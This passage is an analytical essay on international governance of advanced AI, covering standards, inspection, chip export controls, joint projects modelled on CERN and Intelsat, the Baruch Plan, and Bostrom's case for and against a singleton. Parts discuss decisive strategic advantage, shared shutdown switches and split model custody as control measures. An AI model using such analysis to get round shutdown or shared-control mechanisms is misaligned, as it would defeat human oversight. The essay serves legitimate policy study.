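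Standards can gain force later if countries with large markets insist on them. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards for airlines but can't ground an aircraft. The US government checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to those standards, and if a country fails, its airlines can't add new routes to America. An AI standard could work the same way if a government banned the sale of models that failed it. The EU could do this to Google and Meta even if they hadn't signed up to the standard. A ban would have less effect on a Chinese laboratory that earned little in Europe, and none on a government that used its best model only at home.

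### Inspectors

An inspecting body would check whether states and companies kept their promises. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors count and weigh it, seal containers and install cameras, so they would notice if enough for a bomb went missing, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

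Inspectors can miss activities that a state does not declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that included work at the same site. States then agreed on stronger rules that give inspectors wider access in the countries that accept them.

Inspectors of AI would look for large clusters of chips, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Inspection would become harder as training methods improved. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, and the computing needed to match it halved every eight months, then in four years a developer could train its equal in the same time on about 1,600 chips. Inspectors would have to watch many more buildings, and someone could carry a copy of the finished model out of any of them on a few disks.

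The IAEA has no army. If its board finds that a country has broken the rules, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The United States and China, which lead in AI, could therefore each block action against themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets those five countries keep nuclear weapons, so an AI agency built on the same terms might protect the leaders' position while policing everybody else.

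Bostrom (2025) writes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that turning the UN's modest current proposals into something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could take many years or decades. The IAEA's own history supports this estimate. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and it opened less than four years later, but the treaty that gave its inspectors most of their work came into force only in 1970.

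### Controlling the supply of chips

An international body might instead control something AI developers need. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues, who observe that computing power is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect and measure it, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies produce it. A few governments, including those of the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, could decide together who may buy the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

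Governments that coordinated export controls on AI inputs would be copying the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Its members agree on conditions for nuclear exports, but each government still issues its own licences. Together they can deny a country an input without sending inspectors or soldiers there.

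Such power tends to weaken over time, because customers who can't buy an input have a strong reason to learn to make it. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration among countries is lowest for reserves and highest for refining. One country dominates because it built refineries, and others could build them too. Lithography machines are far harder to reproduce than refineries, but similar reasoning applies, so a group that controlled chips would probably keep that control for years rather than permanently. It would also have no power over a dominant AI owned by a member that already had enough chips.

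### Building AI together

States could also build advanced AI themselves. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the example people mention most. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none could afford accelerators as powerful as America's. Members pay roughly according to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. CERN avoids military work and publishes its results. Publishing suits particle physics, but a laboratory that published a dangerous AI model would give it to everyone. A secretive CERN for AI would need people from many countries to work together without anyone leaking the model.

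Joint development need not lead to a single system. In November 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others called on mid-sized economies to develop advanced models together, arguing that they would otherwise have to choose between "dependence and weakness" (Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025). Their project would add a competitor, as Europe did in aircraft when France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970. Airbus eventually overtook Boeing. An international body in that role checks dominance by competing, without needing authority over anyone else.

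Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes something much stronger, modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964. America could have built the system alone but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It accepted partners who had little bargaining power at first, on terms that the members would renegotiate later. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the moon landing in 1969. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, opened in 1971 but stayed small. Cables and regional satellites later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

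Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this design to AGI, with nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| | Early Intelsat | Forethought's plan |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Needed for major decisions | America plus 12.5% of votes, or 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founders |
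| Who does the technical work | Contractors, managed by an American company | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Competing projects | Members could not set up regional systems | Members ban frontier training elsewhere |
| Permanent terms | In force from 1973, with America's vote capped at 40% | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

The other founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares. Added to America's 52 per cent, that makes 67 per cent, just over two-thirds, so America could pass a major decision with the support of every founder and no other shareholder. Four founders could block such a decision. Other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of that 23 per cent and votes were counted only over the other 77 per cent, America would have 68 per cent of the vote on its own, and the founders'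 separate count would be the only remaining check.

The plan also has physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could turn the centres off. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could put it together. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with so many partners could hardly stop the technology from spreading. If so, the project would lose its monopoly, which is the main thing Forethought wants it to have. Forethought thinks the monopoly would give the developers time to slow down, though it lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks.

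Bostrom would rather use a company that people all over the world could invest in. In one version of his model, a single AGI company has shareholders in many countries, governments hold back its competitors, and the US government waives antitrust enforcement so that it can buy them. Foreigners would get some influence without a treaty, but how much would depend on the class of shares they held. In Bostrom's illustration, a top-class share carries 1,000 votes and an ordinary share carries one. If 1 per cent of the shares were top-class and the rest ordinary, the top-class shares would carry 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom also allows for a version with several companies and doesn't choose between the two.

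### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt at international ownership of a dangerous technology came in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that could produce bomb material. The committee thought inspectors alone would be too easy to deceive, whereas an authority that did the work itself would know what to look for. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs.

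Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added requirements that states which broke the rules be guaranteed punishment and that no great power be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only in the later stages, once controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and he insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

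One obstacle was the order of events. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners and stop its own bomb project while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, America would have had to disarm first and trust that nobody was building bombs in secret. Both sides had reason to fear these terms. Voting was another obstacle. Most UN members then sided with Washington, so an authority without a veto would have looked to Moscow like an American one. Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms, so even a fairer plan might have failed.

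Forethought's plan would require something similar of China. To be in good standing, a country outside the project would have to stop training frontier models while an American-led group went ahead. In return it would get limited access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty, and a share of the 10 per cent of equity set aside for such countries. Half of that equity would be divided equally among the countries and half by population, which would give China about 1 per cent. China could buy more, and Forethought encourages it to join, but even if it bought all 23 per cent on offer, the United States alone could outvote it on ordinary decisions. China's laboratories are only months behind the leaders, so its government has little reason to accept this unless it comes to fear the race more than losing it.

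### Could a strong regulator remain a regulator?

The failures so far have mostly come from weakness, but a body strong enough to remedy this could itself become a singleton. The dominant AI might belong to the strongest state in the world, so a body able to stop every dominant AI would have to be able to overrule that state, and nobody would then be able to overrule the body. Since AI is likely to affect almost everything, a body with the final say over AI might have the final say over everything.

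The first step holds only if the regulator waits until an AI is dominant. Overruling a state with a decisive strategic advantage would take enormous power, but stopping a state from getting one might take much less. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) notes that other countries could force a leading country to share its model by threatening war or refusing to supply essential parts for making chips. Several governments could do that together without a permanent body above them, but they would need to know when to act. If understanding what the leader was building required an equally good AI, the regulator would have to develop frontier AI too, and would then have the kind of system it was supposed to restrain.

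The next step in the argument is that nobody could overrule the regulator. This is true of a regulator under one authority, but not necessarily of one whose members must agree. Suppose nine governments share control of a powerful AI, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling to leaders who would abuse it. If six of the nine had to consent, and these risks were independent, the chance of abuse would be about 1 in 16,000, compared with 10 per cent if one government held control alone.

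Requiring so much agreement makes it harder to act in an emergency. If each government had a 60 per cent chance of recognising that the AI had become dangerous, at least six of the nine would recognise it only 48 per cent of the time. One solution is to make the AI easier to stop than to use. If any three governments could switch it off, they would do so in more than 97 per cent of such emergencies. They would also sometimes switch it off needlessly, but that usually does less harm than a seizure of power. These figures are too optimistic, however, because they assume that each government judges independently. America's allies share many of its fears and depend on its army, and nine governments that took advice from the same AI model might all be wrong at once. Daniel Deudney's proposal for dividing control over nuclear weapons has the same weakness.

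The last step, extending authority from AI to everything else, is easiest to resist when the body can only forbid things. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has come close to universal authority in a narrow field. Every UN member has joined, partly because members may not trade those chemicals with outsiders. Two-thirds of the members can tighten the timetable for everybody if majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries agree. But the protocol gives no one an army or any other means of enforcing powers outside that field, such as taxation. An inspectorate that could close dangerous data centres would have more power, but it would still lack Bostrom's second requirement, control over the major features of its domain.

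The dilemma is much more serious for a monopoly developer of AI than for an inspectorate or a group of chip suppliers. Forethought's reasoning starts from the fact that somebody must decide what the first AGI will value and whom it will obey. By default, this would be the governing board of the project that builds it. If that AGI gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, which is more likely if the project needs little from outsiders, the board could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

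Members could also keep the right to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice, which is enough for a country to finish a bomb it has secretly prepared. A right to leave an AI agreement would be safer if a country that left needed more time to build a dangerous system than others needed to respond. Inspectors could lengthen the time needed to build one by keeping chips spread among countries, but better methods of building AI would keep shortening it.

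Whether members can leave in practice may depend on who has the power when they try. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 and left in 2020 without military opposition. When eleven American states tried to leave the Union in 1860 and 1861, the Constitution did not say whether they could, and the other states stopped them by force. Forethought's promise to renegotiate may also depend on who has power at the time. America accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat partly because other countries could build their own satellites, but five years after AGI, its partners might have nothing comparable to bargain with.

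### The case for a single authority

Someone might accept that a strong regulator would become a singleton and welcome this. Kelly considered world government inevitable, but Bostrom gives reasons for wanting one. A singleton could end an arms race by forbidding the weapons. It could also prevent a race to settle space. In Hanson's model of such a race, settlers who spend nearly all their resources on speed overtake those who save some, and much of what they are racing for is wasted. A singleton could also change the rules if competition rewarded those who gave up leisure, art or even consciousness to work harder.

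Bostrom also argues from fairness that if one country or company is going to get a decisive strategic advantage anyway, people would do better to create a singleton together beforehand, because they could agree to share its benefits. Forethought prefers several governments to one for a similar reason. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases moral diversity by eight orders of magnitude, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. Counting this way makes excluding most of humanity look like a small loss, and a person in Nigeria or Indonesia might reasonably count differently.

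States have sometimes solved such problems without a singleton. Besides protecting the ozone layer, they eradicated smallpox during the Cold War, and the superpowers agreed to destroy thousands of nuclear missiles. Bostrom could answer that cheating in these cases was either unprofitable or easy to detect, and that neither might be true in a race to build superintelligence. That seems right, but it only justifies an authority that can verify and enforce an agreement about superintelligence, not one that also decides on taxes or borders.

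### Tyranny and error

The main danger of a singleton is that it might be bad, and Bostrom explains why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. A state that adopts a ruinous policy falls behind its neighbours. Its people can leave, as some three million East Germans did before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Other states can intervene, as Vietnam did when it overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. Inventions arrive from abroad, and people can see that others live better elsewhere. None of this would happen under a bad world government, because there would be no other countries.

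How much this matters depends on how likely a tyranny is to end. Suppose, for illustration, that in a world of many states each has a 2 per cent chance per decade of becoming a tyranny, and each tyranny has a 20 per cent chance per decade of ending. In the long run, about 9 per cent of states would be tyrannies (2/22). A singleton with the same 2 per cent risk, but whose tyranny could never end, would have a 64 per cent chance of being a tyranny after 500 years. To keep that chance to 9 per cent, its risk per decade would have to be about a tenth of an ordinary state's.

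Well-meaning rulers could also make a permanent mistake, for example about whether AIs can suffer or which risks are worth taking. In a world of many states, some would probably try another policy, and the rest could compare the results.

Bostrom replies that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies, so that people could still move between them and learn from each other. He also thinks a singleton need not be as rigid as a large bureaucracy. A federation with free movement would restore some of the lost protections. But its central authority would have to let the societies criticise it and refuse some of its orders, and later rulers could withdraw that permission. An AI designed to enforce the federation's constitution might stop them, though it would also enforce any mistakes in the constitution.

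A world of rival powers can also end in permanent disaster. If arms races carried a 1 per cent chance per decade of killing everybody, the chance over 500 years would be about 40 per cent. A singleton that removed this danger could be worth a considerable risk of tyranny, depending on how much worse one thinks extinction is. Nobody knows the probability of either outcome well enough to calculate whether the risk would be worth taking.

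This uncertainty is a reason to wait, since a permanent singleton can't be undone, while a world of many powers can still create one later. But waiting is safe only if the many powers survive and none takes over first. Similarly, Bostrom argues that trying to impose a singleton on powerful opponents could start a war, and that in some situations trying to prevent one could too.
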